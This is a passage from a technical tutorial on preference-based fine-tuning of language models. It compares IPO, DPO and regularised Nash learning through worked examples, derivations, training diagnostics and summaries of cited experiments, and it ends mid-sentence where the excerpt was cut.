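Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each 80% of the time. Let the reference policy also supply the responses they are compared against, with π_ref = μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and let τ = 0.1. Against μ, the three responses win 50%, 38% and 62% of the time. Response 3 does best because it usually beats response 1, which μ gives most often. IPO therefore moves the policy to (0.45, 0.05, 0.50).

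This policy rarely gives response 2, the only response that beats response 3. A rival that always gives response 3 therefore beats the IPO policy 62% of the time, since it usually beats response 1 and seldom faces response 2. The regularised Nash policy has to be a good reply to its own mixture, so it gives response 2 more often. Solving its fixed-point equation numerically gives the probabilities (0.40, 0.21, 0.39). Always giving response 3 is still the best reply to this policy, but it wins only 55.5% of the time.

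The gap between the two policies depends on τ.

| τ | IPO policy | Best reply wins | Regularised Nash policy | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.18, 0.22) | 62.6% | (0.59, 0.18, 0.23) | 62.4% |
| 0.1 | (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) | 62.2% | (0.40, 0.21, 0.39) | 55.5% |
| 0.01 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 80.0% | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | 50.4% |

When the penalty is strong, both policies stay near the reference, so the choice of opponent hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the IPO policy concentrates on the response that does best against μ, even though that response loses to response 2 four times in five. The regularised Nash policy instead approaches the equal mixture, which no other policy beats. The choice of opponent therefore matters more to a developer who wants to train far from the reference.

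IPO's solution also changes with the data. If μ were uniform and π_ref stayed at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), every response would win half its comparisons and IPO would return π_ref at any τ. The regularised Nash policy would not change.

The two objectives can disagree even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. With uniform μ, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 63%, so IPO favours B. As τ goes to zero, the regularised Nash policy always gives A, since A beats both alternatives. It isn't obvious that A is the better choice, because raters barely prefer it to B, and B is much better at beating C. But B's advantage matters only if C is a realistic alternative, and a dataset might contain C only because an old model used to write it.

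Munos and colleagues provide some evidence from language models trained to summarise online posts. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they trained one model to beat that fixed starting model and another by self-play, in which the opponent is always the current policy. PaLM 2, a larger Google model used as the judge, preferred the self-play model's summaries 79% of the time. The self-play model also beat the starting model more often, in 98.3% of comparisons versus 94.3%, even though only the other model was trained specifically to beat it.

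The KL penalty may explain this last, odd-looking result. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison with a weak opponent, further improvement adds little to the preference probability and may not be worth the extra KL divergence. Improvement adds more against a stronger opponent. Differences in how well each method trained could also explain the result, since Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately. They present the experiments as an illustration of their approach rather than a test of which method is best.

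### What the penalty costs in win rate

Without a penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. The regularised Nash policy loses this guarantee, and the same fact about best responses shows by how much. Since π* is the best response to itself, a rival π' playing against it scores exactly τ KL(π'‖π*) less than π* would:

p(π' ≻ π*) − τ KL(π'‖π_ref) = ½ − τ KL(π*‖π_ref) − τ KL(π'‖π*).

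Subtracting p(π' ≻ π*) from 1 gives

p(π* ≻ π') = ½ + τ KL(π*‖π_ref) − τ KL(π'‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π*).

The final term is never negative, so

p(π* ≻ π') ≥ ½ + τ KL(π*‖π_ref) − τ KL(π'‖π_ref).

The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so π* beats it at least ½ + τ KL(π*‖π_ref) of the time. More generally, π* wins at least half the time against any policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is no larger than its own. So π* is also the equilibrium of an unpenalised game in which both players must stay within that divergence of π_ref.

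In the worked example at τ = 0.1, the divergence from the reference is 0.107 for the regularised Nash policy and 0.266 for the IPO policy. The inequality guarantees the Nash policy a win rate of at least 48.4% against the IPO policy, and its actual win rate is 49.6%. The IPO policy narrowly wins the direct comparison, although it is much easier for a third policy to beat. It also does better against the reference, winning 55.5% of the time to the Nash policy's 52.1%, because IPO trains the policy to beat μ, which equals π_ref here. A developer who needs to beat one known competitor may do better by training against that competitor.

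For a rival that always gives the same response y, the fixed-point equation gives a simpler formula:

p(y ≻ π*) = ½ + τ [log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π*‖π_ref)].

The best reply is thus the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor during training. In the example, this is response 3, whose probability has nearly doubled.

Researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, describe these losses with two versions of the duality gap. In the game with the penalty, the gap is zero for the regularised Nash policy and 0.07 for the IPO policy. In the game without it, the gap is twice the best reply's margin over ½, which is 0.11 for the regularised Nash policy and 0.24 for the IPO policy. An algorithm can therefore bring the first gap to zero and still produce a policy that loses to some rivals.

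For language models, the guarantee can be very weak. At τ = 0.1, the lower bound reaches zero against a rival whose divergence from the reference is 5 greater than that of π*. Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. If the smaller model were the reference and the larger one the rival, τ would have to fall to about 0.001 before the bound rose above zero, unless π* had also moved far from the reference. The actual win rate may be much higher than the bound, because the bound omits the term τ KL(π'‖π*).

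### Raters who disagree

Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three types of rater compare three responses, and each type has a preference about only one pair. Type 1 always prefers the second response to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

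Without a penalty, the reward-maximising policy always gives the response with the highest BT reward, which is the first if ε is slightly above zero and the second if ε is slightly below. The unpenalised equilibrium gives the first two responses probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third 1/3 − ε. A small change in the population therefore changes the equilibrium only slightly, but can switch the reward-maximising policy from always giving one response to always giving another.

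The contrast is weaker when RLHF includes its usual KL penalty. With ε = 0.03, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the RLHF policy produces the three responses with probabilities of about 44%, 24% and 32%. These probabilities change smoothly as ε passes through zero, and the change becomes an abrupt switch only as the penalty approaches zero.

The equilibrium doesn't always preserve variety either. If a bare majority prefers one response to every alternative, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response, whatever the minority prefers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the unpenalised equilibrium stays mixed with high probability under the Luce model, a standard model of random preferences. Real raters may not fit that model.

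*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives a stronger argument. It assumes that each rater has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))), where a larger k means more decisive raters. The BT model then fits each rater but may not fit the population as a whole. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so the best possible value is 1.

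The proof for the equilibrium policy is short. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the logistic function satisfies

σ(k(u − v)) − ½ ≤ k(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k.

Let π be the equilibrium policy and q the allowed policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half its comparisons with q, the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average utility of π is therefore at least 4ℓ times that of q, which bounds the distortion by

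1/(4ℓ) = (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

At k = 5 this factor is 2.53, so the equilibrium policy achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better factor from one comparison per rater. The same factor holds when both players must stay within a fixed KL distance of π_ref, and it also applies to the regularised Nash policy, which is the equilibrium of such a game.

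Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about k for large k, roughly twice that of the equilibrium. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in k, and it may be unbounded if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of independently. IPO probably gains little here from avoiding the BT model. As its penalty disappears, it picks the response with the highest average win rate, as RLHF does, so the lower bound for RLHF without a limit applies to it too.

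These worst-case results concern the average over all users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. If half of users value only the first of two responses and half only the second, any single policy achieves an average utility of ½, while a policy that knows each user's group can achieve 1. Brodkey and colleagues train such a policy, with the same guarantee for every group on a given list, even if the groups overlap. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

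Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. The game's payoff is an average, so a response that some raters love and others hate can score the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. The paper replaces the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and reports better safety results with no significant loss in average win rate.

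### The case for the unpenalised equilibrium

Some researchers want to recover the full 50% guarantee. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues treat it as the main reason for using a game, and criticise earlier methods for converging to the equilibrium of a modified game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the result further from the original equilibrium, so the result may misrepresent what people prefer. Both papers propose solving a series of penalised games, using each solution as the reference for the next, so that the original reference gradually loses its influence.

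The convergence proof in *COMAL* makes a strong assumption, that there is an unpenalised equilibrium giving positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption to prove that a different algorithm approaches equilibrium exponentially fast without any penalty. At such an equilibrium, every response must win exactly half the time against the policy, because a player would drop any response that did worse. A language model gives some probability to incoherent answers, which surely lose more than half the time, so these theorems don't explain why the algorithms may still work well.

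The experimental advantage is also modest. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared their method with one that keeps its original reference. Their best model won 55.2% of comparisons with the fixed-reference model trained at τ of about 0.003, and 51.3% with the one trained at about 0.0007. With roughly 800 test prompts, the standard error is nearly 2 percentage points, so the second result is consistent with a tie. Against the starting model, the more strongly penalised fixed-reference model won 77.0% of comparisons, while theirs won 74.5%.

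A more basic difficulty is that the 50% guarantee holds only for the preferences in the game, which in practice come from a learned model. Ye and colleagues treat the penalty's strength as a measure of how much the developer trusts that model. Without a penalty, a policy may win by giving responses that the model wrongly favours. The experiment in *COMAL* couldn't detect this, because the same preference model labelled the training data and judged the results.

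## Training on a fixed dataset with the IPO loss

Finding the regularised Nash policy takes repeated updates, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does. IPO uses a fixed opponent, which makes a simpler procedure possible. Azar and colleagues derive a loss that needs only a stored set of comparisons, so a developer doesn't have to train a reward model or generate new responses during training.

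### From the optimal policy to a loss

The IPO optimum is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)/Z. As with DPO, the sum Z cancels when one compares two responses. Define the gap

h_π(y, y') = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y')/π_ref(y')],

which is how much more training has raised y than y', on a log scale. At the optimum, every pair of responses satisfies

h_π(y, y') = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ.

To turn these equations into a loss, square the error in each and average over pairs drawn independently from μ:

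L(π) = E[(h_π(y, y') − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ)²].

The IPO optimum makes this zero. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Then L is a quadratic function of the logits, and the only change that never affects L is adding the same number to all of them, which doesn't change the policy. So a single policy minimises L, and there are no other local minima. DPO is less tractable because its optimum under a general sampling distribution usually has no closed form, as Chen and colleagues show.

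The averages p(y ≻ μ) are still unknown. Azar and colleagues replace them with the recorded verdict I(y, y'), which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise:

E[(h_π(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ)²].

The two losses agree only after averaging over all pairs. For a given pair, the verdict averages to p(y ≻ y'), which is generally different from p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ). For example, if y always beats y' and μ is uniform over the two, the first quantity is 1 and the second is ½.

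To see why, expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the terms without π don't affect the minimum, so only the cross-terms matter. Write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h = u(y) − u(y'). With y held fixed, the verdict averages to p(y ≻ μ). With y' held fixed, it averages to 1 − p(y' ≻ μ). Therefore

E[h I] = E[u(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − E[u(y') (1 − p(y' ≻ μ))] = E[u(y) (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)],

where the last step renames y' as y, since both have the same distribution. For the original loss, independence gives

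E[h (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ))] = 2E[u(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − 2E[u(y)] E[p(y ≻ μ)].

The average of p(y ≻ μ) over μ is ½, so this also equals E[u(y) (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)]. The two losses differ only by a constant.

Each recorded comparison can enter the loss in both orders, once with verdict 1 and once with verdict 0. Writing h for h_π(y_w, y_l), the average of the two terms is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

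Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

E[(h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²].

Every labelled pair thus has the same target, 1/(2τ), for the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. If a share p of raters prefers y to y', the target for the gap between y and y' is 1/(2τ) in that share of the labels and −1/(2τ) in the rest, which averages to (p − ½)/τ. With only two responses, this is the gap already found for the IPO optimum.

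In effect, IPO fits log-ratios to these average targets by least squares. Like BT rewards, the log-ratios can't match every pair when preferences form a cycle.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) makes the related point that the substitution in the derivation relies on IPO's particular reward and generally fails for other rewards. A single verdict is an unbiased estimate of a preference probability, but its log-odds are infinite.

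### One training step

Training starts from π = π_ref. For each pair in a batch, the developer computes the log-probability of both responses under the policy and under the frozen reference, forms h, and takes a gradient step on

τ (h − 1/(2τ))².

The factor τ in Azar and colleagues' algorithm doesn't change where the loss reaches its minimum. It makes the derivative with respect to h equal to 2τh − 1, so the derivative is −1 at the start of training for any τ. Without the factor, the starting derivative would be −1/τ.

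Suppose there are three responses A, B and C, the reference is uniform, τ = 0.5, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. The target for h is 1. Initially h = 0 and the loss is 0.5. The derivative of the loss is −1 for A's logit, +1 for B's and zero for C's. One gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the logits to 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This raises h to 0.2, lowers the loss to 0.32, and changes the probabilities to 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332.

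Later steps shrink as h approaches 1. If h overshoots to 2, the derivative is +1 and the next step reduces the gap. The DPO derivative on the same pair is −0.25 at the start, −0.19 at h = 1 and −0.13 at h = 2. It never reaches zero, so DPO keeps widening the gap as long as training continues.

### Where the responses must come from

The symmetry argument requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same μ. Datasets often don't meet this condition, for example when they pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

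Suppose a strong model writes A₁ or A₂ equally often and a weak model always writes B. A₁ beats A₂ 90% of the time, A₁ beats B 80% of the time, and A₂ beats B 90% of the time. If every comparison pairs a response from the strong model with one from the weak model, the dataset contains no comparisons between A₁ and A₂. Minimising the IPO loss then raises the log-odds of A₂ over A₁ by (0.9 − 0.8)/τ relative to the reference policy. If both responses came independently from an equal mixture of the two models, the average win rates would be 75% for A₁ and 60% for A₂, and minimising the loss would raise the log-odds of A₁ over A₂ by 0.15/τ. At τ = 0.1, training on the first dataset multiplies the odds of A₂ over A₁ by 2.7, and training on the second multiplies the odds of A₁ over A₂ by 4.5.

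The widely used UltraFeedback dataset has answers from four different models for each prompt, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). Picking two of the four at random gives each model an equal chance, but the draws aren't independent because two answers never come from the same model. Picking pairs by their scores departs further from independent sampling. Developers who generate their own data can avoid the problem by sampling twice from one model.

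The proof of a unique minimum also requires μ and π_ref to have equal support, meaning that they can produce the same responses. Azar and colleagues give an example without equal support, in which π_ref is uniform over three responses but μ gives y1 and y2 probability ½ each and never produces y3. The loss then fixes only the ratio π(y1)/π(y2), so any probability for y3 is compatible with zero loss and there are infinitely many minimisers.

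If y1 always beats y2 and τ = 0.5, the ratio of y1's probability to y2's has to be e, or about 2.72. The policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99) both satisfy this, although the second almost always gives a response that no rater has seen. Gradient descent from the reference, with a separate logit for each response, instead raises y1's logit by ½, lowers y2's by ½ and leaves y3's unchanged, which gives (0.51, 0.19, 0.31). This is the IPO optimum if y3 wins half its comparisons with μ. A language model is not guaranteed to reach that optimum, because its responses share parameters and an update to y1 and y2 also changes y3.

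Missing support is normal in practice, because a finite dataset contains only a few responses per prompt, while a language model may give some probability to every string.

### The three-response experiments

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on sampled data by training policies with three logits and no prompt. They ran 18,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

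The first dataset has one comparison per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every τ tested, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. With a uniform reference, the least-squares fit gives the exact IPO logits for a, b and c as 1/(3τ), 0 and −1/(3τ).

| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
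| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The second experiment concerns a response, c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it gradually as the penalty weakens. The dataset they print can't produce this result and is probably incomplete. It contains only two comparisons, in which a and b each win once against the other. Since c appears in neither, its logit has zero gradient under both losses, and if the reference is uniform, the uniform policy is the solution for both. Adding one comparison that c loses to a would produce the reported pattern. The DPO probability of c would tend to zero, and the IPO probability would be 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1.

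The derivatives already imply the behaviour seen in this second experiment, so the case for IPO's loss doesn't depend on it. But the experiments involve three responses and policies trained to convergence, and Azar and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

### The gap and the rest of the policy

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) argues that IPO doesn't really enforce the KL penalty. The loss keeps π(y_w)/π(y_l) near the corresponding reference ratio, but multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged. For example, the policy (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99) over three responses has zero loss, yet its KL divergence from the uniform reference is 1.04, close to the maximum of log 3, or 1.10.

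Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem applies only when the data cover every response, and Jiang and colleagues argue that real data almost never do. A better defence is that IPO stops widening the gap between the winning and losing responses once it reaches its target, which limits how much probability training is likely to displace. DPO depends on the same gap but has no target at which to stop. Chen, Malladi and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both the winning and losing responses, so other responses must have gained probability.

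Jiang and colleagues propose a method that maximises the policy's relative probability of the preferred response, π(y_w)/[π(y_w) + π(y_l)], and explicitly penalises the policy for giving low probability to the original fine-tuning data. If those data resemble samples from π_ref, the added term penalises KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the arguments of the usual penalty. This term needs neither samples from the current policy nor a copy of the reference in memory. However, the preference term has no target of its own, so only the added term restrains the policy.

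Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, raise a different problem, which is that IPO and DPO change the policy by the same factor whether or not the reference was already good. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2 on each of two prompts. The reference gives y1 with probability 2/3 on the first prompt and 1/3 on the second. At τ = 0.5, IPO multiplies the odds of y1 by exp(1/3) on both, which raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.74 on the first and from 0.33 to 0.41 on the second. If the ideal policy reproduces the raters' proportions, IPO improves the policy on the second prompt but makes it worse on the first, where the reference already matched the raters. Hu, Kong and colleagues prove that every loss in a broad family containing DPO and IPO has this trade-off.

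One of their alternative losses trains the relative probability of y1 towards a weighted average of its relative probability under the reference model and the probability that raters prefer it. With equal weights, the relative probability would end at 0.67 for the first prompt and 0.50 for the second. In a test with three responses and a very weak penalty, their other proposed loss recovered the target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while models trained with DPO and IPO converged to giving only the first response.

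This is a reasonable criticism if a developer wants answers in proportion to their popularity. IPO is designed to win comparisons, and by that standard moving from 0.67 to 0.74 is an improvement. Hu, Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the right target may depend on the application. Their weighted-average loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't address Jiang and colleagues' objection. The other loss does, because it includes a KL(π_ref‖π) term estimated from the reference's own samples.

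### Margins too small to reverse a ranking

Because every pair has the same target, IPO can fit a comparison perfectly and still leave the losing response more likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that this happens whenever

log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] < −1/(2τ).

Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability 20 below the loser's, which can easily happen when the winner is longer. At τ = 0.1, the IPO loss reaches zero when training has raised the winner's log-probability by 5 relative to the loser's. The loser is then still e^15, or about 3 million, times as likely as the winner. For the winner to be more likely at zero loss, τ would have to be below 0.025.

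DPO has no fixed target, but it also rarely reverses rankings in practice. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs were correctly ordered when validation loss was lowest.

They suggest giving each pair its own margin, depending on how much more probable the loser is than the winner under the reference policy. This would fix the ordering but weaken the penalty for pairs whose reference probabilities differ most. If the margin cancelled the reference log-ratio completely, the target for π(y_w)/π(y_l) would no longer depend on π_ref.

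It isn't clear that developers should want a policy to rank every pair correctly. The exact wording of a long, excellent answer has a tiny probability, and a policy can improve by writing similar answers more often without making that wording more likely than a short reply. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

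### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Some implementations divide this sum by the number of tokens. Hu, Kong and colleagues say this length normalisation is common in DPO-like methods even when papers don't mention it, and cite a 2024 change in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, as evidence.

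If both responses have 200 tokens, an averaged gap of 1 is a summed gap of 200, so averaged IPO at τ = 0.5 has the same target as summed IPO at τ = 0.0025. At τ = 0.1, the averaged target is 5 per token. If half of that came from raising the winner's probability and half from lowering the loser's, each of the winner's tokens would have to become about 12 times as likely, which is impossible for any token whose probability already exceeds 1/12. Most of the gap would have to come from making the loser less likely, and training might never reach the target, where IPO is supposed to stop.

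Averaging also changes the optimum. Writing |y| for the number of tokens, the symmetry argument now applies to log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]/|y|, and the minimiser satisfies

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = |y| [p(y ≻ μ)/τ + c],

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of two responses with the same average win rate, one three times as long moves three times as far on the log scale. No choice of τ makes this the solution of the original KL-penalised objective, unless all responses have the same length. Averaging does have a practical appeal, since summed gaps tend to grow with length and a few long responses can dominate a squared loss.

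Library documentation doesn't always make clear which version of IPO a developer is using. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* manual lists IPO and a separate length-normalised version of DPO as loss options, but its IPO entry doesn't specify whether the loss sums or averages token log-probabilities. EasyDeL, a library built on JAX, also includes IPO in its DPO trainer. It is worth checking whether the code divides by response length before using a value of τ from a paper.

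### Comparisons with DPO on language models

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They used the same two stages for DPO, IPO and several other losses, fine-tuning followed by training on fixed preference pairs. In each main setting they tried at least six penalty values and four learning rates. The models included Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the tasks covered summarisation and general instructions. They also tested two Qwen models on mathematics.

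After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The main difference was between losses that compare the two responses with each other, as DPO and IPO both do, and losses that score each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues average log-probabilities by default and list DPO, but not IPO, as an exception, so they seem to have compared summed DPO with averaged IPO. This is less of a problem than it would be at a shared τ, because they tuned each method separately.

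Hu, Kong and colleagues found a clearer gap. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against its own answers. The length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 6.3% | 4.0% |
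| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| Their weighted-average loss | 14.6% | 20.3% |

With 805 questions, sampling error is roughly 1 percentage point per score, so DPO's lead of about 3.4 points is probably more than noise in the judging. The lead is weaker evidence about the losses, because the settings, τ = 0.05 for DPO and τ = 0.5 for IPO, were the best values from an earlier study, and Hu, Kong and colleagues used a different batch size than that study did. In separate tests on Pythia 2.8B, they set τ = 0.1 for both methods, which holds the two policies to the reference with different strength.

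Results also vary with the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares methods head to head on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. IPO was a strong baseline on Llama, but the paper doesn't single it out on Mistral or Zephyr. The paper's own method, which also uses numerical ratings of the responses, had a high win rate against every alternative on all three.

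These results give no reason to expect better answers from IPO than from well-tuned DPO. They don't refute the overfitting argument, which concerns training to convergence. Developers often train for only one pass over the data, and most of Chen, Malladi and colleagues' smaller DPO models reached their lowest validation loss by the end of the first pass. Stopping there gives DPO some of the protection against overfitting that IPO builds into its loss. IPO's fixed target should matter more when a developer trains for longer or can't tell when to stop.

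### Signs of trouble during training

A falling loss is poor evidence that a policy is improving. In Chen, Malladi and colleagues' DPO runs, the win rate began to decline while both training and test loss were still falling. Hugging Face's trainer records several more useful quantities, including the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses and the reward margin, which is τ times the gap h. The following patterns deserve attention:

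- The log-probabilities of winners and losers fall together. Probability is moving to responses outside the dataset, and the IPO loss can't detect this. Sampling from the policy and averaging log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] estimates the KL divergence directly.
- The reward margin on the training pairs approaches ½ although raters often disagree. A margin of ½ on every pair means zero loss. With two responses and 80% agreement, the true optimum has an average margin of only 0.18, because a fifth of the verdicts go the other way. A value near ½ suggests that the policy has memorised individual verdicts, especially if the margin on held-out pairs is much lower. This check assumes that the loss and the log both use sums or both use averages.
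- The gradient norm jumps on particular batches. The derivative of a squared loss grows with the error, so one long response with an extreme gap can dominate an update. Hu, Kong and colleagues identify this lack of a bound as a source of instability in IPO.
- Entropy drops sharply, or new answers become much longer. The first suggests that the policy is losing variety. The second can raise a judge's score without making the answers better, so a length-controlled comparison is a useful check.
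- The win rate of freshly generated answers stalls or falls while accuracy on the stored pairs improves. The stored pairs no longer represent what the policy writes, and further training on them may do harm.

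## Training on fresh comparisons with online IPO and Nash mirror descent

The IPO optimum depends on the sampling distribution μ, and a fixed dataset gradually stops resembling the policy's outputs. Drawing every pair from the current policy can address both problems. Calandriello and colleagues call this online IPO and prove that it leads to the regularised Nash policy. Munos and colleagues had already proposed Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD) for the same game, and the later methods build on these two algorithms.

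### The online IPO loss

For each prompt, the developer samples two responses, y and y', from the current policy. Human raters can't judge them fast enough, so a preference model trained on earlier human comparisons supplies the probability p that y beats y'. The loss counts the pair in both orders, weighted by that probability:

p (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(−h − 1/(2τ))² = (h − (p − ½)/τ)² + a term without π,

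where h is the gap h_π(y, y') from the previous section. Each pair now has its own target, (p − ½)/τ.

The policy affects this loss through h and through the responses it samples. Online IPO differentiates the loss only through h and treats the sampled responses as fixed data, which programmers call stopping the gradient.

Suppose there are two responses, raters prefer the first 80% of the time, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.1. Online IPO converges to a policy that gives the first response with probability 0.95. If the gradient also passed through the sampling, that probability would be 0.78. A pair of identical responses always has h = 0 and a loss of 25, while a pair of different responses has an average loss of 16 at the online IPO solution. The policy could therefore lower its loss by giving the worse response more often, because more pairs would then contain different responses.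 For the same reason, the value of the online loss is a poor measure of progress.

### Why training settles at the regularised Nash policy

With the sampling distribution held at μ, the only minimum of the IPO loss is the IPO optimum. Online IPO stops moving only when the current policy already minimises the loss on its own samples. Setting μ = π in the formula for the IPO optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ),

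which is the equation for the regularised Nash policy, and that equation has exactly one solution. The argument assumes that the policy can adjust each response separately and still gives some probability to everything the reference can produce.

The Nash policy minimises the online objective only while the sampling is held fixed, as the two-response example shows, although Calandriello and colleagues describe it as the minimiser. The proof also doesn't show that training reaches the stationary point.

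### The same gradient as self-play

In self-play, a policy takes gradient steps to improve its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO moves the policy in the same direction on average.

Write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. For pairs drawn independently from a fixed μ, the algebra of the previous section reduces the IPO loss, apart from a constant, to

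2E[u²] − 2(E[u])² − (4/τ) E[u(y)(p(y ≻ μ) − ½)].

The gradient of u is ∇log π, so the gradient of the loss is

4E[u ∇log π] − 4E[u] E[∇log π] − (4/τ) E[(p(y ≻ μ) − ½) ∇log π].

Now let μ be the current policy. The average of ∇log π under π is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The middle term disappears, leaving

−(4/τ) E[(p(y ≻ π) − ½ − τu(y)) ∇log π(y)].

The gradient of the self-play payoff is E[(p(y ≻ π) − τu(y)) ∇log π(y)]. The ½ makes no difference, again because ∇log π averages to zero. Descending the online IPO loss is therefore the same as ascending the self-play payoff with a learning rate 4/τ times as large. Calandriello and colleagues' code uses a simplified loss that equals the original multiplied by τ, apart from a constant, so this factor does not depend on τ.

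This argument holds for any differentiable network, unlike the one about the stationary point. It fails for a fixed dataset, where ∇log π doesn't usually average to zero.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the match extends to individual samples. The gradient from one pair is a standard policy gradient that scores each response relative to the other. Using both responses can make the gradient estimate less noisy than using only one, but Calandriello and colleagues prove this only under a condition on the policy and the preferences.

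### Why online DPO finds a different policy

Sampling from the current policy doesn't turn DPO into Nash learning, because DPO still fits BT rewards. Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO is stationary when, for every response y,

p(y ≻ π) = Σ_y' π(y') σ(τ[u(y) − u(y')]).

This is the earlier condition for the best-fitting BT reward, except that the current policy is the sampling distribution and the policy's implied reward, τu(y), replaces r(y). If the BT model holds, the RLHF policy satisfies this equation, so fresh sampling does not change DPO's solution.

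With two responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same solutions as their offline versions, which agree only when p = ½.

The difference can be small in practice, however. When the implied rewards are close together, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4, and the equation becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(4p(y ≻ π)/τ), approximately.

This is the regularised Nash policy with a penalty one quarter as large. The same factor relates offline DPO to IPO when preferences are nearly even.

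### Nash mirror descent

Nash-MD repeatedly improves the policy against an opponent that lies between the policy and the reference. This opponent is a geometric mixture,

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β,

with β between 0 and 1. If the policy gives two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives them 0.5 each, the mixture with β = ½ gives 0.75 and 0.25.

At step t, with learning rate α, Munos and colleagues set β = ατ to form the mixture m_t. The next policy is the one that maximises

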